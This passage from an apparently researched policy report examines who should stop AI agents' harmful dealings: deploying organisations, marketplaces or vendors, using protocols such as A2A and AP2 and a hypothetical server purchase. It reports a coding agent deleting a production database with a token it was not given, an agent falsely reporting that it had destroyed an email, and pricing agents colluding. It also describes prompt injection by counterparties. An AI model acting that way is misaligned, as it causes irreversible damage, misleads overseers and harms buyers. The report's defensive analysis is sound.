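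MCP has an optional Tasks extension for longer jobs, which gives each task an identifier and lets it pause for more input. *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* describes a flaw that the security company Mindgard discovered in July 2026. The extension didn't require a check on who was making each request about a task. If a tool relied on the task's identifier alone, anyone who obtained it could read the result, insert responses or cancel the job. An emergency stop without access control lets outsiders disrupt legitimate work. A2A does require an access check before cancellation.

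### What a signed mandate proves

A2A can carry the negotiation, but payment authorisation happens in separate protocols. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, uses signed mandates to record what a buyer has authorised. Its original design has three:

| Mandate | Who signs or uses it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Mandate | The merchant signs the proposed cart, and the buyer then signs to approve it | The exact goods, price and terms |
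| Intent Mandate | The buyer signs in advance, when nobody will be present for the purchase | The goods the agent may seek, the conditions and an expiry time |
| Payment Mandate | The card network and issuer receive it with the payment | That an agent took part, and whether a person was present |

A Cart Mandate would have helped in the server purchase, because someone would have seen the $16,000 total before signing. But a Cart Mandate requires a person to return for each deal, which removes much of the benefit of delegation. With an Intent Mandate, the company could sign once for server hardware costing up to $20,000 and leave the agent to find a supplier. The supplier could check that the mandate was signed with the buyer's key, had not been altered and had not expired, and that $16,000 was within the limit. If the supplier was unsure whether its offer matched the buyer's request, it could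 insist that a person confirm.

Mastercard presented Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, in March 2026. It links the cardholder, the agent and the purchase through a chain of signatures:

1. The card issuer, or another credential provider, signs a credential that ties the cardholder to a cryptographic key.
2. The cardholder uses that key to sign the limits on the purchase, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted merchants. This record also names the agent's key.
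3. The agent signs the final purchase with its own key.

The last step is unnecessary when the cardholder approves the exact purchase in person. Otherwise, a merchant can follow the chain from the final order back to the cardholder and compare the order with the signed limits. The format also lets each party see only part of the record. The merchant can verify the checkout details while the payment network verifies the payment details, so neither needs the buyer's full instructions.

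In both systems, a valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved certain terms, but not that the buyer still wants them. If the buyer signed a $20,000 mandate on Monday and corrected its internal limit on Wednesday, the mandate would still pass a signature check on Thursday. The supplier would learn of the correction only if the buyer had published a revocation and the supplier looked for it.

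The signature also shows little about how the agent reached its choice. Malicious text could lead the agent to choose an overpriced supplier whose offer fell within the limit, and every signature would still be genuine. A signature would resolve the earlier confusion over "support" only if the signed terms defined the word. In a dispute, the mandate might even weaken the buyer's position by giving the supplier evidence that the company had authorised up to $20,000. Card rules and contracts, rather than the signature, determine who bears the loss.

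Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, lets a merchant's website distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated visitors. The agent signs each web request. The signature covers the merchant's domain, the page requested, the time, a number that prevents anyone from reusing the request, and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The merchant gets the agent's public key from a directory and uses it to check the signature.

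This shows the merchant that a recognised agent sent the request and intended it for that site, but not that the agent is following its principal's instructions. Visa, which operates the directory, could still intervene by removing an agent's key. Merchants that checked the directory would then stop recognising that agent, even if the company running it refused to shut it down.

### Proposals to check each action

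Mandates and logins usually grant an agent authority before it acts. Several proposals would add a check before each action, so that a change to the agent's limits could take effect during a negotiation.

AGNTCY already offers part of this in what it calls task-based access control. An administrator writes rules that allow an agent to use a tool, deny it or require approval. When a rule requires approval, the system notifies a person on their registered device, showing which agent is calling which tool, and waits for an answer. Because the system evaluates the rules at the time of the call, a changed rule can apply to the next call without waiting for the agent's credentials to expire.

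The server buyer could put its order-submission tool behind such a rule, giving a manager a chance to stop the order. But the rules AGNTCY describes refer to tool names, so a rule that allowed the tool without approval would apply equally to a $9,000 order and a $16,000 order.

The checkpoint also has nothing to evaluate when one agent writes to another. An MCP request names the tool, but an A2A message has no standard field for the operation, so the receiving agent infers it from the text. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the action and the resources involved. The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing permissions, because otherwise a dishonest agent could grant itself new ones by declaring them.

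Two things are still missing: a way to connect a rule that requires approval to A2A's "authorization required" state, and a standard record of the approval that covers one task and one action and expires quickly. AGNTCY has published an example of such a record but does not issue one yet, and its working group is still specifying the format.

Three individual authors have proposed related protocols as Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF does not endorse a draft by publishing it, and the draft expires after about six months unless its author renews it.

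*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) is the closest match to the server purchase. AADP would determine whether an agent may take a particular action, with particular values, at that moment. The decision can depend on money already spent, funds reserved for other purchases, approval status, and a kill switch. If the buyer connected its corrected limit to AADP, the $16,000 order could be refused even though the agent's memory still held the old $20,000 limit.

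*The Agent Execution Protocol (AEP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a broader contract between an agent's reasoning and a separate enforcement component. At every step, the contract covers what information the agent receives, how it declares what it intends to do, and how it learns whether it may proceed. *Verifiable Agent Protocol (VAP)* (Samal, 2026) adds a statement of purpose to each tool call, which the agent can sign. A reviewer could then compare a purchase, for example, with the reason given for it. But an agent acting on a malicious instruction might declare an ordinary purpose.

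All three are still proposals. Saha and Sato have proposed their drafts for the IETF's standards track, and Majid cites version 04 of both. VAP is an independent, experimental submission, and its first version, 00, had an expiry date of 4 December 2026.

These checkpoints work only if the agent cannot bypass them. Majid therefore requires the organisation's system to withhold any password or network route that would let the agent act directly. The system would also tie each approval to the exact action, so a change in the amount or delivery address would need a new decision. If the connection failed after the agent sent an order, the system would block potentially conflicting orders until someone established whether the first had gone through. This could prevent a replacement agent from buying the servers a second time, but it would also delay legitimate work. Majid has not reported an implementation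 and leaves coordination between several organisations' systems for later work.

The buyer's checkpoint can stop the buyer's own agent from sending an order, but it can't control the supplier's agent, which might already have bought parts for the expected sale. These proposals therefore mainly give the deploying organisation better control over its own side of the transaction.

Government work on common standards is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST is not a regulator, and the initiative itself did not require companies to monitor or stop their agents. The resulting standards could still become binding if regulators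 or government buyers adopted them, or if companies wrote them into private contracts.

The table brings together the duties in these protocols. "Proposed" marks features that exist only in the Internet-Drafts.

| Function | Protocols that cover it | Who holds the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A2A, MCP, AP2, Verifiable Intent, Trusted Agent Protocol and AGNTCY | The supplier's agent must authenticate each A2A request. The buyer's agent should verify the supplier's card. Merchants check agents' and buyers' signatures. |
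| Authority | A2A for access to the remote agent; AP2 and Verifiable Intent for purchases; AGNTCY for tools. Proposed: AADP, AEP and VAP | The supplier's agent checks the client's permissions. The buyer sets and signs its limits, and the merchant checks the order against them. The deploying organisation controls its own tools. |
| Cancellation | A2A, and MCP through its Tasks extension | The client may request it. Under A2A, the remote agent attempts it without guaranteeing success. |
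| Logging | A2A recommends security logs and audit trails. AP2 and Verifiable Intent create signed records. Proposed: VAP adds an audit function | Each company keeps its own A2A logs. Parties to a payment keep the signed records they receive. |
| Warning others | A2A provides notices about a task to its client, but no general warning about a dangerous agent | The remote agent must try to deliver notices the client has registered for. Nobody has a duty to warn other companies. |
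| Duty to stop | A2A requires refusal of unauthorised requests. AGNTCY can block a tool call. Proposed: AADP includes a kill switch | The remote agent must refuse requests that fail its checks. The deploying organisation sets the rules for its own tools. Nobody has a general duty to halt an authorised dealing that is going wrong. |

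## The case for making each deploying organisation control its own agent

Agent protocols let a buyer or supplier refuse, pause or cancel a deal, but they don't oblige anyone to do so when an authorised deal is going wrong. One proposal would oblige each deploying organisation to intervene, but only to control its own agent. In a server purchase, the buyer would answer for its procurement agent and the supplier for its selling agent. Neither could avoid responsibility by saying that its software had acted autonomously.

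The argument starts from what the organisation already controls. The server buyer told its agent to look for hardware, gave it a $20,000 limit and connected it to a tool that could place orders. It also chose, or accepted, software that read the limit only once. The buyer could shut the agent down without asking the supplier, the marketplace or the vendor. If the agent had found a bargain, the buyer would have kept the savings. Companies that could keep such gains and pass the losses to others would have little reason to limit their agents' powers.

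Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, illustrates the point with an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem in a test environment. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke PocketOS's written safety rules but never exceeded the access it had. Brinsa concludes that the damage an agent can do usually depends more on its access than on its instructions.

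PocketOS, the deploying organisation, had a chance to prevent the harm by keeping the token out of the agent's reach. But it was not the only party with a chance to prevent it. The model used a token it had not been given for the task, and the cloud provider carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

### Who holds this view

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), holds a business responsible for its agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company built the agent. The CMA tells businesses to test and monitor their agents, have people check the agents' decisions and correct problems quickly. For example, if an agent keeps ignoring a shop's extended returns policy, the shop should promptly change the agent's instructions or workflow. Breaking consumer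 law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, plus compensation for customers.

The guidance covers dealings with consumers, so it would not apply to the server purchase. It also relies largely on regular review. Staff who read a sample of conversations each week might notice a recurring fault, but they would be too late to stop a particular deal.

On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the UK regulators for financial services (the FCA), data protection (the ICO) and communications (Ofcom) issued a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) describes the statement as an account of how existing law applies to personal AI agents, and of the regulators' work on them. In November, the four regulators sent ministers a letter that, according to the DRCF (2026), sets out what the regulators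 expect of firms that bring personal agents to market.

The individual regulators have taken similar positions. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that a regulated financial firm and its senior managers remain accountable even when the firm buys its AI from another company. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". He was speaking about enquiries into agent testing at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. The ICO had not found any of them in breach.

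In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made the same argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to Brinsa, Ferguson said that when AI companies had described a system as escaping human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed someone's instructions. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) summarises his position as holding human operators accountable rather than their tools. The remarks did not create a rule, and as Brinsa notes, no statute or court decision yet backs them.

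Ferguson's earlier record gives some support to focusing on the organisation that uses an AI product. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. But the FTC is also examining vendors. Five days after the Austin event, BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories and the dangers their technology poses to consumers.

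California has turned part of the argument into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else shared the fault. The law applies to both deploying organisations and vendors, but it does not decide which of them should pay damages or require anyone to monitor an agent while it operates.

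Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make people accountable for it and set points at which a person must approve its actions. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from six government cyber agencies, advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access.

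### What the duty involves

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should enforce safety in the harness around the model. Training can make a model likely to behave well, but a rule in the harness can block a particular action regardless of the model's reasoning. Ng and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the powers its task requires, denying other actions by default and referring unfamiliar ones to a person.

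The server buyer could allow its agent to order only server hardware, from approved suppliers, for delivery to the company's own address. The agent would have no access to other budgets and no way to continue a negotiation outside the marketplace. Its authority could also end with the first order, so that it could not accidentally buy the servers twice. Firms consulted by the DRCF (2026) suggested a similar limit for consumer agents, so that an agent's authority to look for a mortgage would expire once the customer had one.

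The buyer would also treat every counterparty as untrusted, so that nothing in a supplier's message could widen the agent's powers. It could divide the work between two components, since telling the model to ignore suppliers' commands is not enough to stop prompt injection. The first would read the supplier's messages but be unable to place orders. It would pass only the price, quantity and delivery date to the second, which would check them against the formal offer before ordering. A malicious message might still corrupt the figures, but it could not issue a command to the ordering tool.

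Checking the agent's authority again just before it committed to the purchase would have prevented the $16,000 order. The harness should also refuse to order if it cannot retrieve the current limit. Ng and colleagues would go further and have the harness accept a task as complete only when its log contains specified evidence. The buyer's harness might require a record of the limit lookup, a price within that limit and any necessary approval for those exact terms. The agent's own statement that it had checked would not count, because agents can report success wrongly, as the laboratory agent Ash did when it said it had destroyed an email that was still stored on the provider's server.

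Ng and colleagues also propose a way to make changes to the log detectable. Each entry *e* receives a hash, a short code that a fixed function *H* calculates from the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Altering a log entry changes its hash and every later hash. But a company that held the only copy of its log could alter an entry and recalculate the hashes. The supplier would have more reason to trust the buyer's log if the buyer had regularly sent the latest hash to the marketplace.

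These evidence checks are still uncommon. Ng and colleagues found that only two of the 12 agent systems they examined documented anything similar. They also reviewed 52 AI safety incidents from 2016 to January 2026 and identified which part of a harness could have prevented or reduced each one. These judgements were made after the event, so they do not show how often the controls would have worked in practice.

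The organisation would require human approval for larger commitments. The server buyer might send any order above $5,000 to a manager, along with the current limit and any unusual terms. It would need to total related orders, or the agent could split a $16,000 purchase into four $4,000 orders. A lower threshold would catch more mistakes, but a manager who gets dozens of routine requests a day might stop reading them carefully. Firms told the DRCF that agents already act faster than existing governance processes can review their actions, and suggested releasing new capabilities in steps while monitoring them in real time.

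### When the counterparty behaves unsafely

An agent may receive the first sign that something is wrong on the other side. It can refuse a particular request, withdraw from the deal or escalate the matter to a person. In the server purchase, the buyer might set rules like these:

| What the supplier's agent does | What the buyer's agent does |
|---|---|
| Asks for the buyer's spending limit or a password | Refuses the request and continues, unless the supplier persists |
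| Sends text that tries to replace the agent's instructions | Withdraws, saves the message and alerts security staff |
| Proposes moving to an outside message channel | Refuses, and withdraws if the supplier insists |
| Changes the price or terms at the last moment | Pauses and asks a purchasing manager |
| Offers a term with two possible meanings | Asks for a definition, and escalates if the answer is unclear |

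The agent cannot be the only safeguard, because a malicious message that hijacks it may also stop it from withdrawing. The harness needs its own triggers for ending the session, such as when the agent tries to use a forbidden tool or the supplier's messages match a known attack. Escalation should use a channel that the counterparty cannot control. Doug and Mira, the laboratory agents that received a warning about an impostor, checked the warning with the account that the impostor had supposedly stolen.

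Withdrawal also has drawbacks. The supplier may already have reserved stock, and leaving might breach an agreement. A rival supplier could send suspicious messages to drive the buyer's agent out of a negotiation. When the agent has made no commitment and the danger is unclear, a pause often does less damage than continuing or leaving.

These rules mainly protect the agent's own principal. Suppose a supplier's agent notices that a buyer has ordered 500 servers after asking about five. A duty to control its own agent would not necessarily require the supplier to query the order, since the agent is doing its job and the supplier stands to gain. The duty would cover this mistake only if it also required the supplier to take some care to protect the buyer.

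### The organisation sees only its own side

A deploying organisation cannot inspect the other agent's instructions, permissions or model, and may not know whom that agent represents. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. In 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate, the agent gave no verified information about its identity or whom it represented. Blocking every unidentified agent would therefore turn away many genuine customers. In a separate Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

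Supporters can reply that companies have always dealt with strangers whose motives they could not verify. A spending limit works whether the supplier is honest, mistaken or fraudulent. The buyer could also demand more proof of identity as the value of a deal rises, and refuse to place large orders with suppliers that do not provide it.

This reply is convincing where the organisation can cap its own loss, but less so where the harm depends on both sides. Spending limits would not have caught the two meanings of "three years' support", for example, and neither company could compare the two sets of instructions. A buyer's spending limit would also not protect the next company if the buyer's agent passed on a malicious message.

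### An organisation may profit from the harm

The duty works best when the deploying organisation suffers from its agent's failure, but the organisation gains when its agent colludes. A seller whose agent kept prices high, as in the pricing experiments, would have a financial reason to leave it alone. Regulators know of the problem. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) highlights a foresight paper, published by the DRCF in March, that covers simulated price-fixing and collusion by agents.

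Supporters of the duty answer that legal penalties can outweigh the profit. At a parliamentary event described in the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026), Karen Croxson of the CMA said that consumer and competition law still apply and that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do. Companies also choose how their pricing agents operate. Bichler and colleagues found that less frequent price changes based on summary results led towards competitive prices, so a regulator could ask why a seller let its agent track rivals' prices and respond every round.

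The threat of a penalty deters only conduct that is unlawful and detectable. Sellers' agents may keep prices high without any agreement, and each seller's own records may show only ordinary price changes. A duty on each seller to control its agent would therefore need support from someone who could compare prices across the market.

### People who run their own agents

A large company can assign staff to set permissions, read logs and answer an agent's requests for approval. A private person cannot be expected to do the same for an assistant that buys groceries or books flights. Small businesses have a similar problem. Firms told the DRCF that smaller organisations and sole traders in particular need help with data protection rules, but the CMA's consumer law guidance makes no exception for them.

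For many personal agents, the company offering the service can be responsible for controlling them. OpenAI, as the deploying organisation for its subscribers' dots, could set low default spending limits and require approval for unusual purchases. Subscribers would still decide how to grant authority. Business Quarter reports that the FCA's consumer advice describes several options, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within limits set in advance. The FCA also encourages people to find out what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong.

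Firms consulted by the DRCF wanted duties to vary with the agent's autonomy and the setting, so that a consumer's agent and a company's procurement agent would not have to meet the same requirements. Such duties would be more reasonable, but someone would still have to meet them. A person who downloads an open-source agent and runs it on a home computer is both the principal and the deploying party, with no service provider to set limits or monitor purchases. If that person leaves the safeguards off, only the seller, the marketplace and the bank could still stop a bad purchase.

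## The case for making the platform between the agents intervene

A company can control its own agent, but it sees little of the agent on the other side. A marketplace operator deals with both agents. It decides which agents may trade, can require them to send messages through its systems, and can refuse to process an order. Supporters of a duty to intervene argue that operators should have to use these powers when a deal looks unsafe, whichever side is at fault.

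Competition strengthens the argument. Suppose one server buyer's agent rechecks its limit and waits a day before committing, while a rival's agent commits at once. If stock is short, the rival gets the servers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a risk of adverse selection, because safety checks take computing power and time, and agents that run them may lose business to agents that don't. A marketplace could remove the careful buyer's disadvantage by making every buyer's agent recheck and wait.

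### What the research proposes

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, draw an analogy with road safety. Improving an agent's own behaviour is like training a driver, whereas traffic lights and speed cameras affect everyone on the road. They use the term "agent infrastructure" for the equivalent of the traffic lights, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with others. It has three functions:

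| Function | Tools | What a marketplace could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding, certification and agent IDs | Find the company behind an agent, and check claims about it, such as whether a person reviews its actions |
| Interaction | Separate channels for agents, oversight layers, communication protocols, and commitment devices such as escrow | Hold a suspicious order for review, or keep the buyer's payment until the goods arrive |
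| Response | Incident reporting and rollbacks | Gather complaints from every company that has dealt with an agent, and void an order |

Chan and colleagues present these as research directions, and progress on them has been uneven. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature, so a marketplace today could more easily identify an agent than repair the damage it causes.

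Tomašev and several of the same colleagues at Google DeepMind approach the problem through market design. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent markets by whether someone designed them and by how easily trouble can spread from them to the wider economy. It predicts that, without a change of course, a vast market will emerge by accident, with few barriers to contain a crisis. *Distributional AGI Safety* sets out rules for a deliberately designed market. It mainly addresses the risk that many limited agents might together acquire general intelligence that none has alone, a more distant problem than a bad server order. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice, but an ordinary marketplace could adopt several of them.

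### Deciding who may trade

Tomašev and colleagues' rules require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a lasting cryptographic identifier in a central directory, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Logins alone do not provide this. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. A marketplace would have to establish who is responsible before it admitted the agent.

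The lasting identity also makes a supplier's record meaningful, because the supplier can't return under a new name after each complaint. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts. A supplier could similarly use fake accounts to review itself, unless the marketplace tied every account to a real company.

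A seller can also use its good record on other platforms. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a scheme in which a marketplace signs a credential stating, for example, that a seller has completed its past orders. The seller keeps the credential and can show it to a buyer elsewhere. The buyer can check the signature but still has to decide whether to trust the marketplace that issued it.

Earlier experience with online certificates gives reason to doubt Tomašev and colleagues' hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more. Chan and colleagues describe how TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without making the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate, and the same could be true of untrustworthy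 agents.

A deposit is harder to fake. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent's owner would place money in escrow and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. The money could go to the injured party. The deposit would deter even a company that planned to leave the marketplace and had no use for a reputation, but a large one would also keep out small suppliers.

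### Controlling messages and their number

A marketplace can require agents to state important terms in a fixed format. In the earlier case of "three years' support", the order form could require the supplier to specify whether support meant telephone advice or an engineer's visit. This would remove the ambiguity from every order without either company having to notice it, but the marketplace would still have to anticipate which terms cause trouble.

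Bansal and colleagues found that agents prefer the first offers they receive. The platform could also counter this preference by collecting offers until a deadline and delivering them together in random order.

A mistake in a shared rule also affects everyone who follows it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce to each other where to send internet traffic, and which does not verify those announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version, partly because the benefits depend on others adopting it too. Companies could find it just as hard to replace a badly designed marketplace format.

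Chan and colleagues also propose separate channels for agents' traffic. If a malicious instruction began to spread between agents, the operator could close their channel while people continued to shop. Agents would need a reason to use the channel, such as faster responses or higher request limits. At the time of the proposal, in January 2025, agents struggled with websites designed for people, which made a dedicated channel appealing. Chan and colleagues warned that this advantage might not last, and agents have since made live purchases through merchants' ordinary websites. A marketplace may now have to restrict agents' use of its ordinary website as well as reward them for using the dedicated channel.

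Quotas limit how much an agent can do in a given time. Software can make thousands of offers at almost no cost, so an agent might use them to wear down the other party or find its weaknesses. A marketplace could cap the number of offers in each negotiation or, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, charge a tiny fee for each interaction. Either measure would have interrupted the two laboratory agents that answered each other for nine days. But an agent can learn to stay just below a fixed limit, and a low quota would obstruct a buyer with a good reason to contact a hundred suppliers.

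### The server purchase under marketplace rules

The marketplace's most useful rule for the server purchase would be to check the buyer's authority at the moment of commitment. When the buyer joined, it would connect the marketplace to the system that holds its spending limits. Before accepting the $16,000 order, the marketplace would query that system to confirm that the buyer authorised a purchase at that price. The system would compare the price with the corrected $10,000 limit and report that the purchase was not authorised, and the marketplace would reject the order before the supplier set aside any stock.

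The marketplace would have to check orders against the current limit. If it stored the limit only when negotiations opened, it would repeat the agent's mistake and approve the $16,000 order under the old $20,000 limit. The marketplace would also have to keep the limit secret from the supplier. Even yes-or-no answers reveal something about it, because a supplier could submit one price after another until the marketplace accepted one. A quota on attempts would make this harder.

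This check would protect every buyer on the marketplace, including those that had never thought to build one into their own software. Chan and colleagues describe similar oversight layers, in which a monitoring system detects that an action needs review and an interface lets someone reject it. The reviewer could be a purchasing manager at the buyer or someone at the marketplace.

Suspending a buyer's agent for one order over the limit would be disproportionate, since it would also stop the buyer's legitimate purchases. The marketplace could first require human approval for that agent's orders, and suspend the agent if it kept exceeding its authority. A supplier's agent that sent malicious instructions would call for faster action. Tomašev and colleagues would have the market revoke its credentials, freeze its deposit and flag its past transactions for investigation. The marketplace would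 also know which other companies had dealt with the agent and could warn them. Neither A2A nor a duty on each company to control its own agent requires anyone to give that warning.

### Amazon and its rivals' agents

Control over entry also lets a platform shut out competitors. Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, is in a legal dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order, that kept Perplexity's assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August.

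Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the ruling depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's Comet runs on the user's machine, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool, so Amazon could not use federal or Californian computer crime law to keep Perplexity out. Amazon could still set rules through its terms of service. The court's reasoning might not apply to an agent that runs on its vendor's computers, as OpenAI's dots do.

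The court also said that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, for violating Amazon's conditions of use, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service.

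Amazon has both safety and commercial reasons for blocking Muse. It says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. A marketplace that must answer for agents' conduct has good reason to require them to identify themselves, but no comparable safety reason to make them look at recommendations.

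Supporters of a platform duty can answer that the operator should publish its entry rules, apply them to its own agents and give reasons when it excludes someone. An excluded company could appeal to an outside body. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent organisations to have authority to investigate and intervene in agent markets. Under such rules, Amazon could require Muse to identify itself, but would have to admit it if it did so and met the other safety conditions.

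Even under fair entry rules, an operator could favour its own agents in subtler ways. Chan and colleagues note that a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google, and that an agent developer could similarly design a reputation system that works poorly with rivals' products. A marketplace could also refuse to recognise reputations earned elsewhere. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has pushed large messaging services to work with one another, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether similar rules could apply to agent infrastructure.

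### Private messages

A marketplace that reads every message learns the buyer's plans and the lowest price each supplier will accept. If it also sells servers, it could use that information against both. Even an honest operator would hold commercial secrets that attackers would want to steal. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records of which agents deal with which services could also help attackers choose valuable targets.

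The operator can do a lot without reading the negotiation. The authority check needs only the price and a yes-or-no answer, and a quota needs only a message count. A trusted intermediary could hold the identities of the companies behind the agents and disclose them only under agreed conditions, much as internet providers share user information in response to a criminal investigation. The companies could keep their own message logs and hand them over only in a dispute.

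Prompt injection is harder to handle this way, because a marketplace cannot remove a malicious instruction from a message it cannot read. An automatic filter could scan each message and keep only the result, so that no employee read the contents, but the software would still have access to them. Companies would have to choose between confidential negotiations and protection from this kind of attack, and might reasonably choose differently for a $16,000 order and a secret merger.

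### When a platform profits from volume

Many marketplaces take a percentage of each sale. At an assumed commission of 5%, the marketplace would earn $800 from the server order, but only if the order went through. Stricter checks would also delay legitimate orders and drive some customers away.

There is little evidence on how agent marketplaces would respond to this incentive, but Chan and colleagues offer an analogy with social media. Social media companies could make their products more usable by giving users more control over sensational content. The major companies have not done so, perhaps because it would reduce engagement and advertising revenue. Chan and colleagues think AI companies might likewise hesitate to let users restrict an agent's profitable activities. A marketplace might also profit directly from agents' weaknesses, as in Affonso's research on marketplaces that learn to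 exploit shopping agents' biases.

One reply is that buyers will leave a marketplace with a reputation for bad deals. Chan and colleagues think customers will be more willing to use platforms that verify who is behind an agent, as they are with ride-sharing services that check drivers' identities. The threat of losing customers works best against harms that customers notice. The participants in Anthropic's Project Deal could not tell when a weaker model had cost them money, so they would have had no reason to leave.

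A legal duty could instead change what the operator earns. The marketplace might have to return its commission whenever someone reversed an unauthorised order, or charge a flat membership fee instead of a commission. The small fee on each interaction is meant to discourage excessive messaging, but if the operator kept the money, it would have a reason to encourage more messages. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful interests could capture a market's central enforcement system and disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons. Outside oversight would therefore have to cover the operator as well as the agents.

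### Dealings without a platform

On the open web, there may be no marketplace to intervene. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor an agent run on someone's home computer. They suggest that people and other agents that interact with it could report incidents, which would at least create a record. But the reports might not identify the agent's owner, and attackers could flood the system with false ones.

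A company can avoid this problem by allowing its agent to place large orders only on marketplaces with adequate rules. A card network such as Visa may also retain some control, because it still handles any card payment and can disqualify agent providers. Governments could go further and make transactions with unregistered agents illegal, a possibility *Virtual Agent Economies* raises. This would bring much of the open web under some form of common control, but it would also exclude people with legitimate reasons for anonymity.

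A marketplace's strict rules may push trade elsewhere. A supplier that dislikes the checks can propose finishing the deal by email, or move to a marketplace without any. Careful marketplaces could then lose business to careless ones, just as careful companies do when each controls only its own agent. A law that imposed the same duty on every marketplace would remove the careless ones' advantage, but it would not cover two companies whose agents negotiate directly and settle by bank transfer.

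## The case for making model and agent vendors intervene

When two companies' agents negotiate directly and settle by bank transfer, there is no marketplace to intervene, but the agents' vendors often can. Many agents send each step of their work to a model on the vendor's computers and wait for an answer before acting. Supporters of a vendor duty argue that a company with this access should have to use it when its product behaves dangerously.

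A vendor can also correct every copy of an agent at once. Suppose the server buyer's procurement agent is a product that 500 companies use, and that it reads a spending limit only at the start of a task. After losing money, the buyer could repair its own agent, but the vendor could repair all 500 before most of the other customers lost any. The vendor may also be the only company to notice the pattern, because each customer sees one strange order and may blame its own staff. The vendor could compare thirty complaints and find the common cause.

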